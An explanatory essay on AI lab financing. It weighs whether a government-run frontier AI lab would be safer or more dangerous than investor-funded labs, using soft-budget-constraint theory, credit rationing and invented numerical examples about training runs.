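# Capital-market discipline and the pace of AI scaling in a state-run lab

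## Who pays for frontier AI, and two arguments about a state lab

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. No government owns any of them, and each depends on investors who expect a return. Capital-market discipline is the influence that lenders and shareholders can have on such an organisation by setting the price of their money, withholding it or withdrawing it.

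A state lab would be a frontier lab that a government owns, funds and directs. It might not have to please investors, sell products or worry about bankruptcy. It is an open question whether this would make AI development safer, meaning less likely to produce systems that cause grave harm, either through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. One argument that a state lab would be safer is that it could take its time over testing and security. An argument that it would be more dangerous is that no investor could refuse to pay for the next, larger model. Both arguments start from how private labs get their money.

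### Shares, debt, revenue and cloud partners

The largest sums come from selling shares. A buyer of shares gets part of the company and no promise of repayment, so the price depends on what investors think the company will be worth. In November 2026, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that valuation, the existing owners gave up a little under 1 percent of the company. At a quarter of it, they would have given up about 3.5 percent. Investors can therefore restrain a lab without refusing to fund it, by asking for a larger share of the company for each dollar. A lab's financing limit is the most it can raise on terms it can accept.

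Labs may borrow very little. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment. Other companies own the data centres. Some are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that build largely from their own earnings. Others are neoclouds, specialised companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an adviser's reading of securities filings, describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which an entity bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees. A lender who doubts Anthropic's prospects can therefore make its computing more expensive without having lent to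 Anthropic itself.

Cloud companies often invest in the AI labs they supply. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company's prospectus, which it must file before selling shares to the public, showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes. The operating loss was $693 million.

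That leaves revenue, which differs a good deal between labs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors therefore had to cover most of its costs. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its operations produced $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Nearly half of its revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for customers.

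### Why scaling costs so much

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to fit data, a calculation that runs on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Compute is the computing power used to train the model and to run it once finished. Scaling means making models more capable by spending more on compute, data and experiments. It is expensive because each similar gain has tended to require several times as much compute as the one before.

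*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put Anthropic's compute bill at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Two quarters earlier, revenue had covered less than 70 percent of the compute bill. The company has also signed seven contracts for future computing capacity worth $630 billion, and it must pay about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

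Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed the prospectus. In November it raised a further $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The two sums total about $200 billion, less than half of what the company cannot avoid paying. The rest has to come from customers or more fundraising. Even a lab with ample cash and positive cash flow is therefore under revenue pressure, meaning that it needs to show sales or growth to survive or to raise its next round. That pressure comes from the risk of failure, the chance that the lab runs out of money and its owners or creditors close, sell or restructure it.

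### What a state lab could be

A government could get a frontier lab in several ways, with different financial consequences. It could nationalise existing companies, taking over their staff, models and presumably their compute contracts. It could merge the leading labs into one national project. Or it could found a new national laboratory and leave the private companies running, so the state lab would have private competitors from its first day. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though not at the frontier.

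Many arrangements fall short of this. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government can direct parts of a lab's work without owning the lab, or buy a stake without directing its work. The two arguments about safety depend most on who decides how much the lab may spend and who pays if it spends more.

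### The proposals, and what their authors want from them

The best-known proposals of 2024 were about national security and winning a race. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but not required, because the government might contract with a joint venture of labs and cloud companies, much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His main reasons were that a start-up cannot protect its models from Chinese spies and that no private chief executive should command what would amount to a decisive weapon.

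Aschenbrenner also gave safety as a reason. Labs are start-ups "with all the usual commercial incentives", he wrote, and competition could push all of them to race through the most dangerous period. A single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. But in the same chapter he described the project building a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed, and he was not confident that a government would handle the danger competently.

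The leading recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The programme would have given AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear government contracts and put their supplies under a "DX" rating, which gives national priority to defence orders. The companies would have stayed private, so the programme would not have created a state lab, but it would have given them a funder whose stated purpose was to reach AGI first.

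In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argued that the two labs began with public-spirited aims but came to be driven by market incentives. They also doubted that the business can be profitable. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. If investors reach the same conclusion, Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalize the companies as they fail, with no golden parachute for executives or investors.

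They would then split each lab in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The data centres would operate like a water or electricity utility, with regulated charges. The public owner would limit training according to its cost and its benefit to the public, instead of rival companies training ever larger models to impress investors. This last provision matters here because it would replace the limit investors used to impose with a deliberate one.

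The condition Schneier and Sanders set has not been met. They wrote in August 2026, when shares of the chip maker Nvidia were slumping and those of SpaceX, which also develops AI, had fallen within weeks of their first sale. Three months later, Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above their offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares lost much of that gain the same day, but this can hardly be called a rejection by investors.

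Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, wants the government to take over the AI companies without waiting for the markets. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs, and cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. In a second version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. However, the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. At November's prices, fair payment for Anthropic alone could approach $2 trillion.

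In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wondered publicly whether AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism quoted him adding that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as government shareholdings. Thierer's main argument is that markets are a way of finding things out, because many firms try many ideas and the failures are as informative as the successes. Under public ownership, officials would have to pick which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and Thierer expects stagnation and threats to free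 speech to follow. Thierer argues that broad taxes or general regulation could deal with the real concerns.

If a state lab did stagnate, as Thierer warns, anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly for safety reasons might count that in its favour. But a state lab that was poor at finding new methods could still scale quickly by buying more chips than any private company. Thierer's point about markets does not settle how much a government would spend.

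### The relief argument and the brake argument

The relief argument is the claim that a state lab would be safer because it is free of revenue pressure. It has three premises:

1. The need for money leads private labs to cut safety work, such as testing models, securing them and delaying their release when something looks wrong.
2. A state lab would not have that need.
3. Nothing equally strong would take its place.

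Schneier and Sanders assert something close to the opening premise, as does Aschenbrenner. Anthropic's prospectus also shows signs of the pressure. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. This is evidence of competition for business, but it does not show that Anthropic dropped a particular safety test to save money.

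Whether a state lab would need money depends on its design. The utility that Schneier and Sanders want would charge its users and raise capital for new data centres, so half of their state lab would still need money. The weakest point is probably the claim that nothing would replace commercial pressure. The commission's programme would have replaced it with a race against China, and a lab ordered to win that race would also have reasons to skip tests.

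The brake argument is the claim that a state lab would be more dangerous because investors could no longer limit its scaling:

1. The supply of finance limits how fast private labs scale.
2. Slower scaling is safer.
3. A state lab would face a weaker limit.

None of the proposals above makes the brake argument in this form. It is an inference from the economic theory of soft budget constraints, which concerns organisations that can expect a funder to cover their overspending. The argument works only if money is what holds labs back. If they are short of chips or electricity, a more generous funder changes little. Whether state funding would weaken the limit on spending is also open to dispute. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to find trillions, whereas Schneier and Sanders expect it to be stricter than venture capitalists. They put the whole research and development portfolio that Congress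 manages at $200 billion. Anthropic's seven compute contracts total more than three times that, although they run over several years.

The two arguments can both be right. A shortage of money may lead private labs to skimp on safety and also slow their scaling, so a state lab might skimp less on safety but scale faster. There is no reason for these two effects to cancel out. Both grow when money is tight. When investors are generous, a private lab has less reason to cut corners and fewer limits on its scaling, so a government takeover would change little in either respect.

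An invented example shows why their sizes matter. Suppose a private lab has 1,000 researchers, puts 10 percent of them on safety and releases a new generation of models every 12 months. It does 100 person-years of safety work per generation. A state lab of the same size, free of revenue pressure, puts 20 percent on safety. If it releases a new generation every six months, it also does 100 person-years per generation, so the freedom from revenue pressure has produced no gain on this measure. With a new generation every nine months it would do 150 person-years, and with one every four months about 67. These figures understate the disadvantage of scaling faster, because some safety work, such as watching how a model behaves once people use it, takes months however many researchers are available.

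## What a soft budget constraint is

An organisation has a soft budget constraint if it can expect a funder to cover its overspending, and a hard one if overspending would force it to stop or fail. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea to describe state-owned firms in socialist countries. According to his paper *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 2014), he first expressed it in 1976. Economists have since applied it to many other kinds of organisation. The last premise of the brake argument, that a state lab would face a weaker limit on its spending, is largely a claim that its budget constraint would be soft.

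### Firms that made losses and never closed

The firms Kornai knew did not have to pay their bills from sales, savings or loans they could repay, as firms in economics textbooks do. On 1 January 1968 the Hungarian government largely stopped telling state firms what to produce. Firms were to trade with one another and share in their own profits, which would give managers a reason to watch costs and drop products that lost money.

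But firms that lost money stayed open. Kornai (1979), in *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy*, reported that practically no Hungarian firm went bankrupt in the ten years after the reform, even after a steep rise in world prices hurt the country's trade. The state could save a firm by paying a special subsidy, allowing a price increase, waiving taxes or duties, or having the bank lend on easy terms and wait longer for repayment. Firms also gained less from success, because the state taxed away and redistributed almost two-thirds of their gross profits.

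Kornai called a budget constraint soft when it does not really bind the firm's decisions. The firm can spend more than it has without grave consequences because the state will sooner or later cover the loss. A manager in trouble could cut costs and change products, which was hard and might fail, or send a delegation to the authorities to complain and "cry". Many sent a delegation, and so put firms that the reform had made independent back under official patronage.

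The expectation of a bailout matters more than the bailout itself. Kornai argued in 2014 that a single bailout creates a soft budget constraint only if firms come to count on being saved. A firm can also have a soft budget constraint for years without receiving any bailout money, because its managers borrow and build on the assumption that they could get some.

### Investment hunger

Kornai's best-known claim about firms with soft budget constraints is that they develop a nearly unlimited demand for investment and for inputs such as materials, machines and labour. Economists often call this investment hunger. A manager usually gains from running a larger firm. Under a hard budget constraint, a failed expansion may close the firm and leave the manager without a job, so fear of failure limits how much the firm tries to expand. Under a soft constraint, the manager still gains from growth, but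 the state bears most of the loss if the expansion fails.

Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, explained that a firm trying to produce more can run out of buyers, money or physical resources. Private firms usually run short of buyers or money. A socialist firm with a soft budget and plenty of buyers keeps expanding until it cannot find more steel or workers. Kornai traced the chronic shortages of consumer goods, housing, materials and labour in socialist economies to common causes like this.

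High prices do little to restrain such a firm. If the price of a machine doubles, a firm that pays with its own money buys fewer machines, whereas one that can pass the bill to a ministry may buy as many as before. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) described this weaker response to prices as one of the main effects of softness, along with inefficiency and, under some conditions, excess demand. He saw some of the same symptoms in mixed economies, where private and state firms coexist.

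By analogy, a state lab with a soft budget constraint would keep asking for more compute, whatever chips cost, until no more chips or electricity were available. But investment hunger describes what firms ask for, and someone else decides what they get. In 1976 Hungary's central authorities allocated almost half of all investment. Firms initiated the rest but needed a subsidy or long-term credit for about half of that, so they fully controlled only about a quarter of the total. Kornai also found that soft budgets led to thoughtless projects and wasteful construction, so a state lab that received twice as much compute might not train models twice as good.

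### Why a funder pays twice

Officials may rescue firms even when they know that rescues make firms careless. Until 1995, most explanations for this were political. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) then showed that even a funder who cares only about profit may be unable to refuse a rescue. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives a simpler version of the model. The numbers below are invented to fit that version.

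Projects are either fast or slow. A fast project needs one unit of capital and finishes after one period. A slow project needs one unit in each of two periods and yields nothing if it stops halfway. The entrepreneur knows which kind the project is but has no money, so must borrow from a funder that cannot tell the two kinds apart until it has lent the first unit.

Suppose a fast project takes one unit of funding and returns 1.3, for a profit of 0.3. A slow project takes two units to finish and then returns 1.4 after the cost of monitoring (supervising the entrepreneur so that the money is well spent), for a loss of 0.6. No funder would knowingly start a slow project, but the funder learns that a project is slow only after spending the first unit. Stopping then would lose 1.0, while finishing would lose only 0.6, because the second unit brings in 1.4. A funder who wants only profit therefore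 pays for the second unit.

Now suppose two funders split the capital, with one unit each. The original funder has nothing left for the next period, so the entrepreneur has to find a new one, who cannot see how well the original funder has monitored the project. Breaking down the 1.4 shows why this matters. Suppose a finished slow project pays either 5 or nothing, and monitoring during the first period raises the chance of the 5. A sole funder monitors until the chance is 50 percent, which costs 1.1, so it expects 2.5 minus 1.1, or 1.4.

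A new funder who believed in that 50 percent chance would want 2 of the 5 in return for one unit, to break even on average. The original funder would then get 3 instead of 5 if the project succeeded, so it would have less reason to monitor. Suppose it monitors only until the chance is 20 percent, at a cost of 0.1. The project now returns 1.0 on average, or 0.9 after the cost of monitoring, which is less than the unit still needed to finish it. A new funder who foresees this will want the whole 5 to break even, and then the original funder has no reason to monitor at all. The two funders cannot agree on terms, so the project stops.

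The entrepreneur also gains or loses something that the funder cannot take, such as reputation, comfortable working conditions or money diverted from the project. Say the entrepreneur gains 0.2 if the project finishes but loses 0.1 if it stops halfway, because a good deal of effort has been wasted.

| Outcome | Funders' total gain or loss | Entrepreneur's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast project | +0.3 | +0.2 |
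| Slow project, stopped halfway | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Slow project, finished by one funder | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Slow project, if two funders finished it | −1.1 | +0.2 |

An entrepreneur with a slow project who faces a single funder expects to get money for both periods and gain 0.2, so he applies. With two funders, he expects the project to be stopped and to lose 0.1, so he doesn't apply. Dividing capital therefore saves money without anyone having to abandon a project. If eight of ten entrepreneurs have fast projects and two have slow ones, a single funder lends to all ten, making 2.4 on the fast projects and losing 1.2 on the slow ones, for a net gain of 1.2. Two funders lend only to the eight and make 2.4 between them. If more than a third of the projects were slow, a single funder would lose money on average and do better to lend to no one.

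With these numbers, an entrepreneur with a slow project gains by applying whenever the chance of a second payment is above one in three. A government could therefore refuse most requests for more money and still attract many bad projects.

In the model, a funder cannot solve this by promising never to pay twice, because once the project is under way both sides gain by abandoning the promise. Dewatripont and Maskin also doubt that threats of punishment would deter the entrepreneur, whom the funder may need to finish the project. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the funder would be better off if it could bind itself to the promise but cannot. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu have used the same reasoning to explain why centrally planned economies innovated poorly, and Haizhou Huang and Xu have used it to explain why risky research may do better with several financiers.

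Dividing the capital does not always harden the constraint. Dewatripont and Maskin prove that it changes which projects get money only if finishing a slow project returns more than it costs with one funder but less than it costs with two. If the return were 1.6 with one funder and 1.1 with two, the slow project would get its second unit of capital either way, so private investors can also keep funding bad projects. If the return were 0.8 with one funder, even that funder would stop.

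Maskin and Xu conclude from the model that competition between state firms for customers will not harden their budgets as long as one authority controls the money. If they are right, a state lab could compete with private labs for users and still expect the treasury to cover its overruns.

### What a hard constraint costs

A funder who refuses to pay twice also turns away good projects that take a long time. In an extended version of their model, Dewatripont and Maskin let capable entrepreneurs choose between a quick project with a moderate profit and a long one with a high profit. If capital is spread over many small banks, these entrepreneurs choose the quick project, because they would have trouble paying for the second half of the long one. If banks are large, the entrepreneurs choose the long project. Large banks also fund some incompetent entrepreneurs, but the resulting losses are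 smaller than the profits from the good long projects.

An economy of small banks and quick projects can sustain itself, and so can one of large banks and long projects, although the second can leave everyone at least as well off. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on long relationships with banks, seemed less prone to short-term thinking than American and British ones. They acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, and the comparison does not show that banking caused the difference.

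This result gives some support to the relief argument. AI safety research may take years and bring in no money along the way. If so, a lab that depends on repeated fundraising, unlike one with a patient funder, has a reason to avoid it even if it would eventually pay off.

### Other reasons for a rescue

Politicians may have their own reasons to keep funding a project. Suppose that finishing a slow project would return only 0.9 even with a single funder, so a bank would stop. A government that values the jobs at another 0.3 counts the return as 1.2 and pays for the second period. Maskin and Xu point out that such motives add to the commitment problem rather than replace it. National prestige would have the same effect. A frontier lab employs few people for the money it spends, so prestige, or the fear of falling behind a rival country, would probably matter more than jobs.

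Kornai thought Hungarian officials also had a less public motive for covering the loss on a failed investment, which was to avoid the question of who was responsible. Several authorities, a bank and the firm had usually approved the investment together, and none of them wanted anyone to press that question. Each could say that it had wanted something different and had compromised.

Public ownership may also give the borrower a say in whether a project continues. In a model by the economist David Li, which Maskin and Xu summarise, a private bank makes this decision alone, but under public ownership the project continues if either the bank or the enterprise wants it to. With the slow project that returns only 0.9, the bank would lose 1.1 by finishing and 1.0 by stopping, so it prefers to stop. The entrepreneur would gain 0.2 from finishing and lose 0.1 from stopping, so the bank would have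 to pay the entrepreneur at least 0.3 to agree to stop. That is more than the 0.1 the bank would save, so it lets the project continue.

In Li's model, the budget is soft because the people who run the project have power over its funding, regardless of how many funders there are. The leaders of a state lab might have such power if they sat on the body that set its budget, or if officials needed their help to judge the lab's technical claims.

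Maskin and Xu also describe work by Erik Berglöf and Gérard Roland on what else the funder could do with its money. Suppose a bank has one unit left. It can finish the slow project and get 1.4, or start a new project. If new projects return 1.5 on average, the bank drops the slow one, and entrepreneurs who foresee this do not apply with slow projects. If new projects return only 1.2, it finishes the slow one. Budgets are therefore soft where good new projects are scarce. Soft budgets also leave less money for new projects, because some of it goes into finishing bad ones.

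This applies only partly to AI. New training methods appear often, so even a government that is the only funder might drop a late programme for a better design. But that switch would not reduce the lab's total spending, which would fall only if the government had a more attractive use for the money outside the lab, such as hospitals or tax cuts.

In another of their models, Berglöf and Roland put a bank between the government and the firms. The bank can close its bad projects or ask the government for money to continue them. A bank with many bad projects earns little, so the government pays a larger share of the cost, and asking becomes more attractive than closing them. One way the government can harden the budget constraint in this model is to give the bank more capital at the outset. If the bank is free to choose how many projects to fund, it will then keep enough in reserve that it later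 closes bad projects instead of asking for money.

### What softness is not

A soft budget is different from a large one. A state lab that received $100 billion and could not get any more would have a hard budget constraint, while a lab with $1 billion would have a soft one if the treasury always covered its overruns. The lab with $100 billion would almost certainly scale faster at first. Anyone worried about the speed of scaling therefore has to consider both how much a government would give and whether it would give more later.

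A subsidy also doesn't make a budget soft if the government fixes it in advance and keeps to it. A public museum may cover a third of its costs from tickets and the rest from a grant. If it overspends and the grant stays the same, it has to cancel exhibitions or dismiss staff. Its budget constraint would be soft if it could expect overspending to bring a larger grant. Reopening the financial plan after the fact is one of the two main features of softness that Maskin and Xu take from Kornai. The other is a close administrative relationship between the firm and the authority that funds it.

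Whether a budget constraint is soft also has little to do with whether anyone is trying to make a profit. In the Dewatripont-Maskin model, the funder who pays twice is interested only in profit. Maskin and Xu count the US government's bailout of savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders) as the same problem in a market economy. A charity, by contrast, does not seek a profit but may still have to close when its donors stop giving.

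The relief argument depends only on the lab being able to survive without revenue, which a fixed grant would allow. For the brake argument to hold, the government must also give the lab more money than investors would, either at the start or later. A lab with a fixed, moderate grant could therefore be free of revenue pressure and still have a limit on its scaling, provided the government could resist paying more.

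The Dewatripont-Maskin model explains why bad projects continue. Every project in the model starts with one unit of funding, so it does not explain why a government would give a lab a large budget in the first place. Investment hunger can explain why a lab would ask for a large budget, but not why a government would agree. The theory of soft budget constraints therefore supports only part of the brake argument.

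### A late training programme and a dangerous one

Applying these works to frontier AI is an inference, since neither Kornai nor Dewatripont and Maskin discussed it in them. Dewatripont and Maskin's model fits best when a training programme is late. Suppose a lab has spent $10 billion on an AI model, its full expected cost, and finds that it needs another $10 billion to finish. The finished model would be worth $14 billion. A government that is the lab's only funder pays, because finishing reduces its loss from $10 billion to $6 billion. A private lab may have to turn to new investors, who cannot tell how well the earlier ones supervised the work. If they expect only $9 billion from the finished model, they refuse, and the programme ends.

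In this case the state lab trains a model that the private lab would have abandoned, as the brake argument predicts. But a lab that drops its failures early may still advance faster overall, because it can move its chips and researchers to a better model. The comparison also exaggerates how much some private labs depend on new investors. Anthropic could have paid the second $10 billion from its cash reserves without asking anyone.

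A hard budget constraint stops projects that have become unprofitable, but danger to other people does not by itself make a project unprofitable. Suppose training is on schedule, but tests midway suggest that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Finishing it would cost another $10 billion and bring in $30 billion, while the expected harm to the public is $50 billion. If the funders bear none of that harm, they will pay for the rest of the training whether there is one funder or many.

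A government that fully counted the harm to its citizens would stop the project, because finishing it would leave the country $30 billion worse off, unless it also saw a military advantage worth $40 billion. The government might not even learn of the danger. In the model, the funder automatically discovers that a project is slow, but a dangerous capability is harder to see than a missed deadline, and officials who had approved the programme might prefer not to look, much as the Hungarian officials avoided the question of responsibility.

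Soft funding could make a dangerous programme safer if the lab can repair the model. Suppose the lab could release its finished model now for $2 billion, since few customers would want it unrepaired, or spend $10 billion on another year of safety work to produce a model worth $14 billion. A sole funder would pay for the extra year, because it gains $4 billion from the repair and only $2 billion from immediate release. If the lab needs new investors, and they expect the repaired model to bring in only $9 billion, no one will pay for the repair and the lab has a reason to release the model as it is. But if the unrepaired model could earn $5 billion, even the sole funder would make more by releasing it, and only concern for the harm would give it a reason to wait.

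## What investors discipline, and what they ignore

Capital-market discipline combines a financing limit, revenue pressure and a risk of failure. A start-up that is short of money usually faces all three, but an organisation can face any one of them alone.

An AI developer can face a financing limit, revenue pressure or a risk of failure without facing the other two. A research institute that lives on an endowment has only a financing limit, because it cannot spend more than the endowment allows but needs no sales and is unlikely to close. An AI group inside a very profitable company may be under revenue pressure only, if it has to show growing sales to defend next year's budget even though the parent could afford to give it more and would not let it go bankrupt. A lab with plenty of customers and willing investors faces only a risk of failure, since it could still fail if a court ordered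 it to pay for a disaster that its model had caused.

The relief argument is mainly about revenue pressure, and the brake argument about the financing limit. The risk of failure is relevant to both because it can make a lab either spend less or take bigger chances.

### Why lenders refuse instead of charging more

A lab that needs money may not be able to get it by offering a higher return. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed why interest rates may not rise until lending matches demand. A higher rate drives away borrowers who expect to repay, but it deters those with long-shot projects less, because they will repay only if the project succeeds. It also encourages borrowers to choose riskier projects once they have the loan. Beyond some point, raising the rate reduces the amount a lender can expect to get back.

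For example, suppose ten firms each want to borrow $100 million. Nine have projects that are certain to return $120 million. The tenth has a project with a one-in-four chance of returning $300 million and otherwise returns nothing. The lender cannot tell them apart. At 18 percent interest all ten apply, and the lender can expect about $109 million back per loan. At 25 percent the nine sound firms drop out, because they would owe more than they earn, and the lender can expect only $31 million from the one that remains. A lender with $500 million therefore does better to charge 18 percent, lend to five firms and turn away five that look the same. A rejected firm could not get a loan by offering 25 percent, because the lender would know that only the risky firm could gain from borrowing at that rate.

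Economists call this credit rationing, where a lender may refuse to provide money however high an interest rate the borrower offers. It applies most directly to neoclouds and other companies that borrow to build data centres. Labs mostly sell shares, and a shareholder, unlike a lender, gets part of the gains if an unlikely bet succeeds. Stiglitz (1995) explains in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if firms sell shares instead of borrowing, although in models with other assumptions it can affect shares too. In all of these models, investors try to work out whether they will get their money back and don't consider harm to other people.

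### Debt as a check on spare cash

A company that earns enough does not have to raise money from investors. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) examines companies with free cash flow, the cash left after they fund every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this cash, but managers often prefer to keep it because running a larger company brings them more power, higher pay and more promotions to hand out.

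Jensen's remedy was debt. If a company borrows and passes the money to its shareholders, its managers must use future cash to repay the loan, and lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if they don't. A promise to pay larger dividends is weaker, because managers can break it.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had a combined cash flow of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring even though, by the estimates Jensen cites, each dollar spent on exploration produced at most about 90 cents of value. They also bought retailers, mines and makers of office equipment, generally with poor results. Oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, so investors seem to have noticed the waste. But only takeovers, or the threat of them, made the companies cut back, and many took on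 large debts in the process.

This looks much like the investment hunger that Kornai found in state-owned firms. Among AI developers, Google DeepMind is probably the most exposed to it, because its parent can pay for new models out of earnings. Jensen thought debt mattered less for fast-growing companies with good projects and no spare cash, because they must keep returning to investors, who judge their plans each time. OpenAI fits that description fairly well.

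Anthropic is harder to classify. Its computing contracts bind it much as debt would, but they commit it to more scaling rather than to returning cash to shareholders. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders will keep most of the control through a special class of shares, so outside shareholders could not easily replace managers who overspent.

Debt is also a poor check if the borrower can renegotiate it. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Oliver Hart and John Moore in which managers want to invest as much as they can, whatever the return. Long-term debt that they cannot renegotiate makes it hard for them to borrow more. Managers with too little of this debt invest in bad projects, while too much forces them to pass up good ones. Hart and Moore assume many creditors, who would struggle to agree on new terms. A state lab that owed money to its own treasury would have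 only one creditor, which would probably be willing to ease the terms.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

When a company is close to failing, debt can make its owners reckless. Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued that no one would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would be tempted by projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because most of the gains would go to the owner and most of the losses to the lenders.

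Suppose a lab has $8 billion left and owes lenders $10 billion in a year. It could finish testing its new model and release it cautiously, which would certainly leave it with $9 billion. Or it could skip the tests and rush the model out, with a 20 percent chance of ending up with $20 billion and an 80 percent chance of ending up with $2 billion. Rushing is a much worse plan, since it leaves $5.6 billion on average. But if the lab is cautious, the lenders take the whole $9 billion and the shareholders get nothing. If it rushes, the shareholders have a 20 percent chance of keeping $10 billion, which is worth $2 billion on average, while the lenders' expected repayment falls to $3.6 billion.

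If the lab owed only $2 billion, its shareholders could expect $7 billion from caution and $3.6 billion from rushing, so they would want it to finish its tests. The temptation to gamble therefore comes from being nearly bankrupt. Lenders know this and protect themselves by charging higher interest, supervising the borrower or refusing to lend. A lab that has borrowed little may still be tempted if it owes large sums under computing contracts, because its suppliers would bear the losses instead of lenders.

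How much care a company takes also depends on what kind of failure it fears. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm takes too little care to avoid accidents if it mainly fears running out of profits, but may take more care than the harm would justify if it mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks most AI start-ups worry more about falling behind their rivals than about rare disasters.

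### Four training runs

Imagine four training runs that cost $10 billion each. The profitable ones bring in $15 billion and the unprofitable ones $6 billion. The dangerous ones do $20 billion of harm on average to people who are neither investors nor customers, and the safe ones do none. Suppose for now no one can make the lab pay for the harm.

| Training run | Investors' gain or loss | Harm to outsiders | Net effect on everyone | Do investors fund it? |
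|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable, safe | +$5 billion | none | +$5 billion | Yes |
| Profitable, dangerous | +$5 billion | $20 billion | −$15 billion | Yes |
| Unprofitable, safe | −$4 billion | none | −$4 billion | No |
| Unprofitable, dangerous | −$4 billion | $20 billion | −$24 billion | No |

Investors prevent $20 billion of harm when they refuse the dangerous run, but they refuse it because it is unprofitable and would have done so just as readily if it had been harmless.

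Investors remove less danger in this way if dangerous runs tend to be profitable. Suppose labs propose ten dangerous runs and ten safe ones. If half of each group is profitable, investors stop five of the dangerous runs. But the capabilities that make a model dangerous may also make it valuable. If eight of the dangerous runs and two of the safe ones are profitable, investors stop two dangerous runs and eight safe ones. Four-fifths of the runs that go ahead are then dangerous, compared with half of those proposed.

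A general shortage of money stops more runs. If investors can earn 60 percent elsewhere, they will refuse to fund even the profitable runs in the table, including the dangerous one. The brake argument relies on this effect. It could be large, but investors would still drop the least profitable runs first, whether or not those were the most dangerous.

Investors also ignore benefits to outsiders. An unprofitable training run might produce a model that helps researchers study how to control AI systems, and their findings might be worth $10 billion to the world. If rivals could use the findings for free, the lab would earn little from them, and investors would still refuse to fund the run. A government might reasonably pay for it.

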